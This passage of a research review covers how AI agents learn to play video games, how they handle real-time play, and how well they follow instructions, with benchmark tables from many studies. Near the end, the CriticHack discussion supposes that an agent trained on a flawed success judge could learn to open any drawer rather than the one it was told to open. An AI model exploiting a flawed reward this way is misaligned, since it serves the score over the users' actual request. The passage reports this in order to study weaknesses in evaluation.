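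The main attraction of the Coding Player is its low cost. An hour of play costs $54.70 when GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the models used as a player, plays directly. Having the same model write a program to play the game costs $10.80 per game, and the program then plays for $0.13 an hour. Programs supplied 88% of the training examples.

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on these demonstrations by behavior cloning, giving more weight to the actions just before progress rose. The resulting agent, Game2Player-9B, improved on both sets of held-out games.

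| | PlayerBench progress | PlayerBench success | GameWorld progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B before training | 14.3% | 5.2% | 30.0% |
| Game2Player-9B | 31.2% | 15.0% | 53.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.7% | 39.0% | 64.3% |
| People playing for the first time | 69.4% | 51.8% | Not tested |

The 15 human players had the same instructions as the models. They played in real time, while the games paused for each decision by a model, so the human lead is probably larger than it looks. Training more than doubled the agent's progress on PlayerBench, but the agent still made less than half as much progress as a person new to the game.

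The GameWorld result is the strongest evidence in this group that practice in some games helps in others, because a different team built that test and it shares no games with the training collection. But the gain is smaller when the model acts without reasoning first, with training raising GameWorld progress only from 28.7% to 33.9%. The demonstrations may therefore have improved the model's reasoning about a paused game more than its direct control. Some of that reasoning came from the stronger models that served as VLM Players, so the agent did not learn it from the games alone.

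### Programs as teachers

Game2Player mostly reuses games that people designed. In *From Game Generation to Game Playing*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent write the games too. Their game-playing agent, Script2Play, learned from 41 generated games on the Roblox platform and from Minecraft. All 150.3 hours of its demonstrations came from programs that read each game's internal data and played with keyboard and mouse inputs.

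In one generated game, the player crosses a bridge with moving lasers and a gap. The teaching program predicts where the player will be when its next key press takes effect, waits for a laser to pass, jumps the gap and stops at a colored marker. The trained agent has to produce the same actions from the current image and the instruction.

The games are designed so that an agent has to follow the instruction to succeed, rather than rely on habit as STEVE-1 often did. Each scene has at least two possible targets, such as all the red objects or all the blue ones, and a player who shoots the wrong color must fail. The coding agent has to repair or discard any game that a player can often win by standing still, pressing random keys or pursuing the wrong target.

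Script2Play succeeded in 69.6% of the OpenHA tasks in Minecraft, the best result among the specially trained agents in the comparison. Game-TARS-mini, which had trained on far more human play, succeeded in 64.5%, and the general-purpose model Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 82.7%. Like Game-TARS, Script2Play had practised in Minecraft, so these tasks do not test it in a new game.

A controlled comparison suggests that scripted demonstrations can train an agent better than human ones. Liu and colleagues trained two copies of the same model on about 8.7 hours of Minecraft demonstrations each, one on demonstrations by people and the other on demonstrations by programs. On 136 held-out tasks, the copy trained on program demonstrations succeeded 53.3% of the time, compared with 35.1% for the other copy. Training on 40.4 hours of human play raised the human-data result only to 40.6%, although it did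 better on menu tasks. One likely reason is that the programs go straight for the stated goal, while people playing freely often do not.

The team tested Script2Play on games in other engines, including five solo games from OmniGameArena, a benchmark built in Unreal Engine 5. On these five games, Script2Play averaged 0.640 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the best general-purpose model in the comparison, averaged 0.473. The games paused during each decision. Script2Play had only five attempts at each game, so the scores for individual games are imprecise. In ViZDoom, Script2Play averaged 12.9 points, a little below Game-TARS-mini's 14.5.

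Programs can also correct an agent's mistakes during practice. *APPRENTICE* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used a rule-based program for each of nine existing browser games from GameWorld. The programs first supplied demonstrations. The agent then played on its own, and at each step that game's program supplied the action it would have taken itself.

Some mistakes matter much more than others, so the team measured how many wrong steps in a row, σ, the agent could make before the program could no longer rescue it. Each step then received the weight

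κ = 1 + β/(1 + σ)

where β sets the strength of the effect. If a single wrong step is fatal, σ is 0 and the weight is 1 + β. If the agent can make nine wrong steps and still recover, the weight is only 1 + 0.1β.

Corrections helped the agent recover from situations that rarely appear in good demonstrations. In NS-Shaft, where the player drops from platform to platform, the agent trained only on demonstrations slid off a conveyor belt and did nothing until it landed on spikes. After training with corrections, it steered in mid-air to a safe ledge. Across the nine games, its success rate was 4.7% before training, 43.3% after demonstrations and 57.8% after corrections.

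Zhou and colleagues tested the agent on the same nine games with new random starting conditions. The results show that one small model can learn several fast games well, but not whether it could play a tenth game. Adding one to the training would require another expert program.

### Does a variety of games produce a more general agent?

The hope behind these projects is that practice in many different games will prepare an agent for new ones. The projects differ considerably in how well they can test this.

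| System | Training games | Source of supervision | Test outside the training games |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMA 2, self-trained | ASKA or generated city scenes | Gemini's scores | Generated natural scenes |
| Player-1 | 16 purpose-built games | Human recordings, then game scores | GameWorld and ViZDoom |
| Game2Player | 518 existing web games | Programs and vision-language models | 50 PlayerBench games and GameWorld |
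| Script2Play | 41 generated games and Minecraft | Programs | Five OmniGameArena games and ViZDoom |
| Apprentice | Nine existing browser games | Programs, including corrections | Same games with new starting conditions |

The most direct evidence that variety helps comes from Player-1. Ouyang and colleagues trained the model on 2, 4, 8 or 16 games while keeping the total number of episodes at 25,600. Its success rate on the 100 Minecraft tasks rose steadily, from 39.3% with two games to 51.7% with 16. Since the agent did not play more episodes, the choice of games must account for most of the improvement.

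But practice in only two games, a 2D shooter and a 3D navigation game, had raised success from 17.7% to 39.3%. Adding the other 14 games raised it by another 12.4 percentage points. Those games included sword duels and other close combat, and many of the Minecraft tasks involve fighting a creature with a sword. The larger set was thus both more varied and more similar to the test, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of variety and similarity. None of the 16 games closely matches gathering resources in Minecraft, and success at those tasks improved much less.

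Script2Play tests the role of similarity more clearly. Liu and colleagues sorted some of their Roblox games into combat, obstacle courses and dodging, then trained a separate model on every combination of these groups. They tested each model on one OmniGameArena game for each skill.

| Training games | Monster Shoot (combat) | Obstacle Run3D (obstacle course) | Last Stand (dodging) |
|---|---|---|---|
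| Combat | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Obstacle courses | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Dodging | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| Combat and dodging | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| All three | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.43 |

Models without combat training scored nothing in Monster Shoot, and the other two test games also required practice in the matching skill for a good score. Skills the models had practiced transferred impressively well, given that the test games ran in a different engine and looked different. Combat practice also seemed to help in Last Stand when the model had trained on dodging too. Training on obstacle courses hurt performance there because it taught the agent to keep moving forward, so it fell off the platform sooner. Similar negative transfer held back shared Atari networks.

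The team chose its mixture of games partly by checking which skills public benchmarks require. That is a sensible way to build a useful agent, but it makes success on those benchmarks weaker evidence of generality. For example, two of the generated games are called Line defense and Center defense, and two of the four ViZDoom test maps are called Defend Line and Defend Center. Even a close match between a generated game and a test map does not guarantee a good score. Script2Play beat Game-TARS-mini on Defend Line by 22.9 points to 15.2 but lost on Defend Center by 7.7 to 14.0.

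Game2Player has by far the most varied collection, and its gains on GameWorld show that the training also helps with games outside that collection. But both the collection and GameWorld consist of browser games, and a collection covering more than 25 genres probably includes games similar to many of those in GameWorld. Jiang and colleagues found that more training examples improved play on PlayerBench, but not whether this was because the examples came from more games or simply because there were more of them. Their collection is large enough to test this. They could train one model on 50 games and another on 500, with the same total number of hours, and test both on a genre that neither had practised.

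## General-purpose models playing games without game training

Most of the agents described so far learned from play, through human recordings, rewards or machine-made games. Another view is that this training is unnecessary, because a capable enough general-purpose model could work out how to play a game much as it works out how to use new software. In 2025 the evidence was against this view, since Gemini Pro completed only 7.0% of the SIMA 2 team's game tasks without further training. Newer models have made it more plausible, with Gemini 4 Argon outscoring all the specially trained agents in the comparison on the Minecraft tasks that Liu and colleagues used.

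### Beating Minecraft by writing programs

In October 2026, four agents running on Gemini 4 Argon defeated the Ender Dragon, the boss at the end of Minecraft. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind gave general-purpose coding agents one goal and let them decide how to share the work. Each agent played by writing short JavaScript programs instead of using the screen or pressing keys. One program might walk to a certain place and mine all the iron ore within 16 blocks. Mineflayer, an open-source library for programming Minecraft bots, ran each program and returned text about the player's position, health, inventory and any errors. The agent then wrote the next program.

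To reach the dragon, players have to collect rare items in a dangerous underground dimension, craft twelve Eyes of Ender, and use them to find and open a portal. A thrown eye flies towards the nearest portal, so one agent threw two from different places, recorded their flight every 50 milliseconds, and calculated where the two flight paths would cross. The calculated point was 43 meters from the portal room. The team opened the portal after 13 hours and 17 minutes.

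The fight took almost 14 more hours. Ten crystals kept healing the dragon, which Minecraft guides explain, but an agent pointed this out only about 21 hours into the run. Gemini 4 Argon has a great deal of information about the game from its training data, but the agents evidently did not always use it when it mattered. They won after 27 hours and 14 minutes. By then they had written 2,783 programs and died 605 times, with each player dying about once every 11 minutes. The run cost about $520 at the model's introductory prices.

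Mineflayer did much of the work that a player using native controls has to do alone.

| Job | With Mineflayer | With a screen, keyboard and mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Finding ore | The program reads the exact positions of nearby blocks, even behind solid rock | The player digs and looks |
| Getting there | A plugin plans a route around obstacles | The player steers, jumps and climbs |
| Crafting | The program gives one command | The player opens a menu and moves items with the cursor |
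| Fighting | The program reads each creature's position and orders an attack | The player turns, aims and times each click |
| Following the dragon | The program reads its health and current phase of behavior | The player judges from its health bar and movements |

The run is therefore good evidence about planning, programming, teamwork and recovery from failure over more than a day, but it hardly tests perception or control. Faldor and colleagues say playing from pixels with a keyboard and mouse "remains much harder". Most commercial games have no library like Mineflayer. The agents also played on Easy difficulty, where monsters do less damage and hunger cannot kill a player.

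One run shows that the agents can win, but not how often. It was the team's first launch, so they did not pick the best of many attempts. Still, even a setup that wins only one time in five would sometimes win on its first attempt. Two community projects had also recently reported killing the dragon, which makes a fluke less likely, but both had more help. One gave a Claude Opus 5 agent 37 high-level Minecraft tools, and the other used a fixed world on Peaceful difficulty.

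### Playing from the screen when the game waits

*GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 170 tasks based on browser games such as Pac-Man, Tetris and Minesweeper. Researchers also tested Player-1 and Game2Player on it. The model receives the rules, the goal and a screenshot, but not the game's internal data. It replies with one action, which usually lasts 200 to 500 milliseconds. The game pauses while the model computes its reply. Each task allows 100 actions, and this limit does not reset if the character dies and the game restarts.

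Software scores each attempt from the game's internal data, and reports whether the agent reached the target and how far it got:

progress = (best score − starting score) / (target score − starting score)

The result is limited to between 0 and 1. An agent that has to collect ten coins and never holds more than six makes 60% progress but does not succeed.

In the first published results, from April 2026, the best model succeeded on 21.2% of the tasks and made 41.9% progress on average. A person who did not know the games succeeded on 55.3%, and one who had practised succeeded on 77.1%. *AutoPILOT* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that by November GPT-6.1 Sol was succeeding on 84.1%. The gap between models and people has therefore closed, at least when the games pause. This does not prove that the model plays better than a practised person, because each human score came from only one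 person and the limits on play differed somewhat between the two studies.

Part of the improvement came from the harness, the software around the model that determines what information it receives and retains, and how its replies become actions. The 84.1% result used a harness called VISTA, which keeps earlier screenshots in full detail and lets the model inspect them again. Jiang and colleagues had measured average progress of 64.3% for GPT-6.1 Sol in a different setup.

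GameWorld's games come with written rules, and many are famous enough for a model to know them already. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, removes both advantages. Luo and colleagues write that the model plays unfamiliar games without written instructions, so it has to discover how each game works, infer the goal and decide how to act. Zhao and colleagues report that an off-the-shelf model achieved a perfect score with VISTA. This strongly supports the rival view, because the model had no game-specific training and could not rely on knowing the rules. However, the games in ARC-AGI-3 wait for each action.

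### Twenty-one moves during one response

Many games keep running while a model decides what to do. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces RealtimeBench to measure how much this matters. Its 180 tasks cover six types of game, and each task can run either live or with the game paused while the model responds. Models receive a text description of the game and choose from a list of legal actions, which largely removes problems with vision and mouse control. The last action stays in force during each response.

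The team compared GPT-6.1 Sol with Jev, a decision model that chooses among given options instead of writing text. GPT-6.1 Sol took about 19 seconds per response on average, while Jev took about half a second. A score of 100 means reaching a fixed target, such as eating 85 pieces of food in Snake.

| Game type | GPT-6.1 Sol, paused | GPT-6.1 Sol, live | Jev, paused | Jev, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
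| Mario (platform game) | 48.2 | 6.2 | 29.3 | 21.8 |
| Snake | 42.7 | 0.1 | 39.7 | 15.0 |
| Tetris | 57.1 | 0.0 | 26.7 | 17.7 |
| Temple (avoiding obstacles) | 43.9 | 0.6 | 25.7 | 10.9 |
| River (steering and shooting) | 38.0 | 0.1 | 41.6 | 8.6 |
| Bird (timing wing flaps) | 33.2 | 2.0 | 6.9 | 7.1 |
| Average | 43.9 | 1.5 | 28.3 | 13.5 |

GPT-6.1 Sol won five of the six game types when the games paused, but none when they ran without pausing. Its average fell to 1.51, while Jev's fell to 13.51.

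In Snake, the snake moves 1.5 squares per second, and GPT-6.1 Sol's median response took 14 seconds, so the snake made about 14 × 1.5 = 21 moves during one response. On a board 20 squares wide, it could cross the board and hit the wall before the model's first answer arrived. GPT-6.1 Sol's live score was about 0.1, or one piece of food in ten games. Jev's median response took a third of a second, in which the snake moves about half a square.

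Much shorter delays can also be fatal. In one recorded game, turning left was safe when the model received the description. The model took 824 milliseconds to respond, but the snake moves every 667 milliseconds, so it had already moved one square further down, and turning left killed it.

Faster hardware would only partly solve the problem. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a separate test with a similar name, also ran tasks on a clock that advanced with the number of tokens a model generated, regardless of server speed. Claude Opus 5 completed 70% of the tasks when they paused, 30% on this token clock and 14% in real time. More reasoning helped all six models tested when the tasks paused, but had mixed effects when time was passing. In the real-time games, people succeeded 72.0% of the time and the best agent 31.7%.

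The effect of a delay on a model's score depends on what happens in the game during it. In *LiveCraft* (2026), an open-world test, model calls averaged 14 to 45 seconds. GPT-6 Astra scored 15.8 with the world paused and 11.5 at full speed, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 21.0 paused and 27.7 at full speed. One possible reason is that much more game time passes when the world keeps running, which can help with slow tasks but also gives enemies more time to act.

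### Programs that play while the model thinks

The Minecraft agents could reason slowly because their programs kept acting for about half a minute at a time. AutoPILOT, the harness that Zhao and colleagues built on VISTA, applies the same idea to games seen through the screen. In each response, the model can send one action, a fixed sequence of actions, or a short program that reads the screen and keeps playing by itself. The program returns control to the model when it finishes or reaches a situation it wasn't written to handle.

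In one space shooter, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote a program that finds the ship by its blue pixels and incoming bullets by their magenta ones, then steers the ship away from the bullets while firing. Such a program took about 0.4 seconds per step, while a typical response from the model took 6.1 seconds even with little reasoning.

When GameWorld's games ran in real time, GPT-6.1 Sol's success rate fell from 84.1% to 42.9% with VISTA, but only from 82.9% to 80.0% with AutoPILOT. Zhao and colleagues collected another 120 browser games, including 40 in which a player who does nothing soon comes to harm. On those 40, the success rate was 16.7% with VISTA and 62.5% with AutoPILOT.

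AutoPILOT's success depended heavily on retrying. In the 40 dangerous games, it won without losing first only 11.7% of the time. After a loss, the model could study what went wrong and rewrite the program, and restarting took very little time. Retrying would take far longer in a game where each defeat means replaying a long mission. Finding a ship by its color is also much easier than recognizing a partly hidden enemy in a realistic 3D scene, so results from browser games may overstate how well this approach works in other games.

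### A slow planner above a fast controller

A general-purpose model can plan for a smaller controller trained on gameplay, instead of writing a new program for each game. Gemini Pro did this for SIMA 2, but only in selected demonstrations. Several newer systems have measured results.

*HISTEVE 1.0* (Tang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes HiSTEVE, which plays Minecraft with GPT-4o as its planner and a 7-billion-parameter vision-language-action model as its controller. The planner chooses one small task at a time, such as mining a log, and keeps a record of progress. The controller carries out the task by issuing keyboard and mouse actions 20 times a second. A third network monitors for signs that the task is finished, then returns control to the planner.

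With the same controller, this arrangement achieved 25.0% success on 14 long tasks, compared with 10.7% when handing over after a fixed number of steps. Improving the controller alone through reinforcement learning raised its success on short tasks from 65.1% to 80.7%, but success on long tasks stayed at 14.3%.

*TaskFrame* (Wang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) separates planning from control more completely. It trains a 9-billion-parameter planner that divides a Minecraft goal into steps once, at the start, so the controller does not have to wait for it again. For each step, the planner passes the controller a list of numbers that represents the goal, which the controller combines with the latest images. The controller killed the target animal or monster in 51% of attempts, compared with 31% for JARVIS-VLA, a model trained to produce Minecraft actions directly.

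The team also changed only the goal given to the controller. It succeeded 25% of the time with an empty goal, because attacking whatever is nearby sometimes works, but only 13% of the time with a wrong goal. This drop shows that the controller was following the planner.

Researchers have also built planner-controller systems for games other than Minecraft. *ZETA* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) trained a controller on about 4,000 hours of people playing Grand Theft Auto V, a crime game with driving, shooting and flying. Every 200 milliseconds, the controller uses an image to choose gamepad inputs that start 200 milliseconds later, so the previous inputs can continue while it computes the next ones. A slower part called the Brain keeps the memory and reviews the objective. For example, the controller can change route by itself if a road is blocked, but after recovering a stolen car it calls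 the Brain to decide what to do next.

ZETA completed 20 hours of the main story. It also played Grand Theft Auto VI, which was not in its training data, but a sequel is a much easier test of transfer than an unrelated game.

### One small model without a planner

RTC-2B, a controller with 2 billion parameters, has no higher-level planner and does its own reasoning during play. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2026, *Think Offline, Act in Real Time*) trained it on 395 browser games outside GameWorld. It learned first from a 27-billion-parameter model's play and then from changes in the games' scores. On 31 GameWorld tasks, it matched the larger model's average progress of about 21.8%.

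RTC-2B keeps a queue of actions, each lasting 200 milliseconds, so that it doesn't stand still during a response. If a response takes L seconds, the queue must already contain at least L seconds of actions, and the response must add at least another L seconds. The model therefore has to plan at least 2L seconds ahead. A three-second response requires 15 actions in the queue and 15 new ones, the last of which finishes six seconds after the image the model used. If an enemy appears just after that image, the agent may not react to it for six seconds.

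Qiu and colleagues compared RTC-2B with programs that the larger model wrote and revised between attempts. Across all 170 GameWorld tasks, with the games running, the programs averaged 47.8% progress and RTC-2B averaged 30.9%. The comparison favors the programs, because each program score is the best of up to eight one-minute attempts, while RTC-2B had a single three-minute attempt. But the larger model's programs did better than its own play on 20 of the 31 tasks that it also played directly.

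A compromise is to have the large model write advice between games. In RealtimeBench, GPT-6.1 Sol studied Jev's failures, tested corrections in paused games and wrote instructions for Jev. After two rounds, Jev's live average rose from 13.51 to 24.19. Pan and colleagues developed separate instructions for each type of game, so the result does not show that the advice would help in a new type.

### Where the division of labor fails

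A correct plan can become wrong by the time the controller carries it out. TaskFrame is especially vulnerable because it plans once and does not revise the plan after a failure. If it plans to attack a cow and then collect the meat, the second step is useless once the cow escapes. ZETA can replace its objective, but the game pauses while the Brain does a full review, so ZETA does not yet combine deep planning with uninterrupted real-time play.

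TaskFrame also cannot decide by itself when to move on to the next step, so it relies on outside software. General-purpose models are not very reliable at making this decision. When Tang and colleagues showed GPT-5.5 short sequences of Minecraft images, it judged an unfinished task complete 20% of the time, compared with 14% for their specialized network. If the planner moves on too early, every later step may depend on an item the player does not have.

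A planner can also request something the controller cannot find or do. If the instruction is "Mine the iron ore" and no ore is in view, the controller has to search for it. TaskFrame's controller remembers only about one second of play, so it could easily search the same cave twice. Its tests barely measure how well it can search, because the mining tests started inside a chamber made of the target block and the combat tests placed the animals a few blocks away.

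HiSTEVE reduces the problem by limiting its planner to types of task the controller has learned. This stops the planner from assigning many tasks the controller cannot do, but also from assigning a new skill when a game requires one. The controller can also fail at permitted tasks. In Minecraft's menus, it often opened the right screen and then made mistakes while moving several items into place.

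TaskFrame's controller predicted human players' actions only slightly better when Wang and colleagues gave it steps written by people instead of steps from the planner. Most of the remaining errors came from the controller, so a better planner would do little to improve TaskFrame.

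## How agents fail on new instructions

When TaskFrame's controller fails to kill a cow, the cause may be poor aim. But an agent can also fail because it mishandles the instruction. This happens in four main ways, which need different remedies.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Unknown word | Asked for a birch log, the agent cannot tell which trees are birches |
| New combination | The agent can find red flowers and blue beds, but not a blue flower |
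| Ignored instruction | Asked to pick a flower, the agent chops a tree, as players in its recordings usually did |
| Unrecognized completion | Asked for one log, the agent collects it and keeps chopping |

A success rate alone does not distinguish between these failures. Researchers began to isolate them in small artificial worlds, where they could choose every word the agent received.

### Learning words from nothing

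In *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World* (2017), Hermann, Hill and colleagues put an agent in a room with two objects and gave it a one-word instruction, such as "pencil" or "striped". The agent earned 1 point for choosing the matching object and lost 1 for choosing the other. It started with no knowledge of language and learned nothing from reward alone, even after millions of episodes. It learned the words once the team added training tasks such as predicting the next image or guessing the instruction from what it saw.

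An agent that already knew 20 object names learned another 20 much faster than one that started from scratch. Knowing just two names also helped, because the agent had already learned to see objects and walk towards them. An agent can therefore learn words slowly partly because it is still learning to see and move.

*BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018) measured how much training an agent needs to learn to follow instructions in a 2D grid world. The instructions combine a few verbs, colors, objects and positions, as in "put a ball next to the blue door", but the grammar allows 2.48 × 10¹⁹ of them. An agent needed roughly 150,000 to 190,000 demonstrations to learn to go to a named object in a single room 99% of the time. On the hardest of the 19 levels, an agent trained on a million demonstrations succeeded 77% of the time. *BabyAI 1.1* (Hui, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues,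 2020) raised this to 90.4% with three minor changes to the network, so part of the difficulty had come from the original network's design.

### Known words in new combinations

Hermann and colleagues also trained an agent on about 90% of the possible color-shape combinations, then tested it on the rest. It could find a red pencil without having seen one in training. Both objects in each test were unseen combinations, so the agent could not succeed by ruling out a familiar one.

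In *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) did the same with verbs. Their agent learned to find every object in a set but to lift only some of them. When asked to lift the others, it succeeded almost every time. In a harder version, it put objects on a bed or tray with over 90% accuracy, although it had only practised lifting those objects.

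Negation was much harder. The agent had to "find something that is not a box" in a room with a box and one other object, so a random guess would be right half the time.

| Words practised with "not" | Accuracy with "not" and other words |
|---|---|
| 6 | 40% |
| 40 | 60% |
| 100 | 78% |

After training with only six words, the agent went to the object it should have avoided more than half the time. Hill and colleagues suspect that it had learned "not a box" as a name for the other training objects instead of learning what "not" means. More varied training made the general meaning of "not" more useful to learn.

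The agent's viewpoint mattered too. In a smaller version of the putting task, agents that saw a 2D grid from above succeeded with 40% of new combinations, compared with 63% for agents in a 3D room. When the grid view moved with the agent, accuracy rose to 60%, which accounts for most of the difference. An agent that always sees the world from its own position may reuse a skill in a new place more easily. This is an argument for training in first-person games, but lifting worked in almost the same way for every object in the experiment, whereas "ride the horse" and "ride the boat" may require quite different controls.

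### Reading a description of unfamiliar rules

Instructions can also explain how a game works. Zhong, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2019), in *RTFM*, built a grid game called Read to Fight Monsters, in which the rules change every episode and a short document describes them. In one episode, the goal is to defeat the Order of the Forest. The agent has to combine several facts:

1. The document lists goblins as members of the Order.
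2. The goblin on the grid is a fire monster.
3. According to the document, "fanatical" weapons defeat fire monsters.
4. There is a fanatical sword on the grid, so the agent should pick it up and attack the goblin.

The game includes a second monster and a second weapon to mislead an agent that does not use the document. In the simplest variant, the team's network won 83% of games with rules it had not trained on, compared with 49% for an earlier design. The results varied widely between training runs.

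In RTFM, the grid contained the same words as the document, which made it easy to match the two. *Grounding Language to Entities and Dynamics for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Hanjie, Zhong and Narasimhan, 2021) removed this help in Messenger, a game about carrying a message to the right character. People wrote the manuals in their own words, so a thief might appear as "the crook" or "the mugger", while the grid contained only symbols. The agent had to learn from rewards which symbol was the thief.

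In Messenger's hardest stage, there may be two thieves, and only the one coming closer has the message. No agent won more than about 10% of these games. The best one used a pretrained text encoder, so it had some knowledge of synonyms, but it still struggled to connect phrases like "rushing away" with movement on the grid.

Pretrained vision-language models have overtaken much of this work. They already link words to pictures, so they don't need 150,000 demonstrations to learn what a red ball is. They can also use written rules, as GPT-6.1 Sol did on GameWorld, or play without them, as in ARC-AGI-3.

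Still, knowing the words is not always enough to follow an instruction, even in BabyAI's simple world. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) tested Jev, the fast decision model from RealtimeBench, on a text version of BabyAI. Without practice, Jev completed 20.8% of 250 missions. The prompt did not explain what each action does or that a "go to" mission ends when the agent faces the object, but adding such explanations raised success only to 25.6%. A stronger model might do much better, but words like "ball" and "door" were probably not the main obstacle.

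### Does the instruction change what the agent does?

An agent can act the same with or without an instruction, even if it has learned every word in it. Researchers can detect this by starting the agent from the same scene several times and giving it the right instruction, a wrong one or none. Suppose two agents stand in front of a tree with a flower nearby, and each makes 100 attempts under each condition.

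| Instruction | What the researchers count | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Chop the tree" | Tree chopped | 80 | 80 |
| None | Tree chopped | 70 | 30 |
| "Pick the flower" | Tree chopped | 65 | 5 |
| "Pick the flower" | Flower picked | 10 | 55 |

Both agents would score 80% on an ordinary test. But the right instruction raises Agent A's success rate by only 10 percentage points, compared with 50 for Agent B. When asked for the flower, Agent A usually chops the tree anyway. Agent B does neither task in 40 attempts, which could be due to poor control or trouble with the word "flower".

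Researchers need to count both outcomes, because a second instruction that merely confused the agent would also make it chop fewer trees. The wrong instruction should also make sense. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) tested four robot policies with their original instructions, instructions with a different noun, and random sentences. Random sentences reduced success at the original task for all four policies. Changing the noun often had a smaller effect, so some policies probably kept doing the original task when the instruction named something else. A test with only random sentences would have overstated how closely those policies followed instructions.

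Among game agents, TaskFrame's controller passes this kind of test fairly well, because giving it a wrong goal lowered its success even more than giving it an empty one. SIMA also did much better than an agent trained without language.

The most detailed recent tests use robot arms instead of games, but they test the same kind of vision-language-action model. Fang, Feng and colleagues (*When Vision Overrides Language*, 2026) tested π0.5, a leading robot policy, on a standard set of tasks. It succeeded 96.9% of the time with instructions and 51.7% without them. They then asked for different but feasible tasks in familiar scenes. The robot did what they asked in 13.2% of attempts and carried out the scene's original task in 60.9%.

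Removing the object from the old task raised π0.5's success in one group of scenes from 24.4% to 54.4%. The robot could therefore do many of the new tasks, but had failed at them because the familiar object was present. In the original tests that used one scene for several goals, success without an instruction was only 10.2%, so those tests did require language.

### Why training encourages the shortcut

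Behavior cloning can teach an agent to ignore instructions even when every label is accurate. In many datasets, the scene almost gives the instruction away. *APT* (2026) expresses this with entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If H(g | o) is the remaining uncertainty about instruction g once the network has seen observation o, then

lowest loss without instructions − lowest loss with instructions ≤ H(g | o)

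If 95% of recordings from a forest are labeled "chop the tree" and 5% "pick the flower", the uncertainty about the label is −0.95 log 0.95 − 0.05 log 0.05 = 0.20, so using the instruction can reduce the average loss by at most 0.20. If the two labels were equally common, the limit would be 0.69. Training also tends to favor simpler networks, and a network that ignores the instruction is simpler than one that uses it.

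Training with instructions can make very little difference to an agent's success rate. *LangForce* (2026) trained one robot policy with instructions and another without them. On 24 tasks that closely resembled the training data, the policy with instructions succeeded 47.8% of the time and the other 44.6%.

This is why Script2Play's training scenes contain at least two possible targets. Liu and colleagues also varied the wording of instructions, the characters, the themes and the camera views, while keeping the skill the same. Training this way should make an agent less likely to associate one scene or phrase with one action.

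*InstructMove* (2026) reports more encouraging results for π0.5 on a test where the scene alone does not reveal the target. When the researchers changed the instruction to name another object in the same scene, the robot lifted that object 53% of the time, about as often as the original target (48%). But it often grasped something even when the instruction named no object in the scene, so language affected what the robot reached for more than whether it reached.

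Correcting the shortcut during play has helped less. For this, Fang and colleagues used a method related to the classifier-free guidance in STEVE-1 and SIMA. Their best version raised π0.5's success on the new tasks from 13.2% to 21.7%.

Such guidance can also strengthen the opposite shortcut, in which an instruction triggers a memorized movement regardless of where the object is. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) addresses this by separating two pathways through which the instruction affects the robot's actions. It strengthens the pathway that uses the instruction to locate the object in the image and weakens the one that goes directly from the words to a movement.

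An agent may also do the task it is given but ignore instructions about how to do it. For example, it may follow "go to the village" and ignore "stay on the path". *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) suggests that current robot training may teach models to treat language mainly as a label for the task, which gives them little practice at adjusting their movements to a request. Most game tests would miss this failure because they check only the result.

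### Five steps at 80%

A small weakness in following instructions becomes a large one over a long task. If an agent completes each step 80% of the time and needs five steps, its chance of finishing is

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

To finish 90% of five-step tasks, an agent would need to succeed at each step about 98% of the time. This assumes that each step is equally difficult and that earlier steps don't affect later ones. In a real game, a sloppy early step can make the next one harder, for example by leaving the character in a hole.

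BabyAI's results may reflect such extra difficulty. The agent succeeded 97.9% of the time on a level with single commands, but 87.7% on a level that needs the same skills and combines up to four commands. Even if every instruction had four commands, an agent that completed each command at the single-command rate would succeed about 92% of the time. The longer instructions may also have been harder to learn from the same number of demonstrations.

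Retries can make up for many errors, but only if the agent notices that a step has failed. If it always notices and gets one more attempt, its success rate at each step rises from 80% to 96%, and it completes a five-step task 82% of the time. If it notices only half its failures, those rates are 88% and 53%.

An agent also needs to notice when it has finished a step, because one that keeps chopping after collecting its log may never start the next step. In HiSTEVE, a network that detects finished steps more than doubled success on long Minecraft tasks. *AceAction-5M* (2026) tries to teach this by labelling recordings of 3D games with the overall goal, each stage and the individual skills. The labels show when a player moves from one stage to the next, which short clips with one instruction each leave out.

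A separate model that judges success can also make mistakes. *CriticHack* (2026) tested Robometer, a model that scores robot attempts from images, on 3,584 attempts to open a particular drawer. When the researchers kept the images but changed the instruction to "pick up the cup", the scores fell almost to zero, as they should. When the instruction named the wrong drawer instead, attempts that had opened the right one received higher scores. Robometer could recognize the type of task but not which drawer the instruction named. An agent trained on such scores could learn to open any drawer, regardless of which one it was told to open. SIMA 2's self-training uses a different judge, but "gather the red berries" would test it in a similar way.

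### Minecraft and goals without words

Minecraft is useful for studying new instructions because players can combine mining, building, farming, fighting and crafting in a huge number of ways. Nobody could record a demonstration with a written label for every possible request. STEVE-1 avoids most of the labelling by treating what players achieved, such as breaking a log, as the goal of the actions that led up to it.

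Documentation from CraftJarvis, a group that develops Minecraft agents, explains that each goal is a list of numbers, z, representing 16 consecutive frames. MineCLIP, a network trained to match Minecraft video with text, produces it. A second network, called the prior, turns a written instruction y into a goal of the same kind:

p(τ, z | y) = p(z | y) × p(τ | z)

Here τ is the resulting play. The first factor covers what the instruction means, and the second covers the skill of carrying it out. STEVE-1 can therefore learn the skill from unlabeled play and needs labeled clips only to learn what instructions mean.

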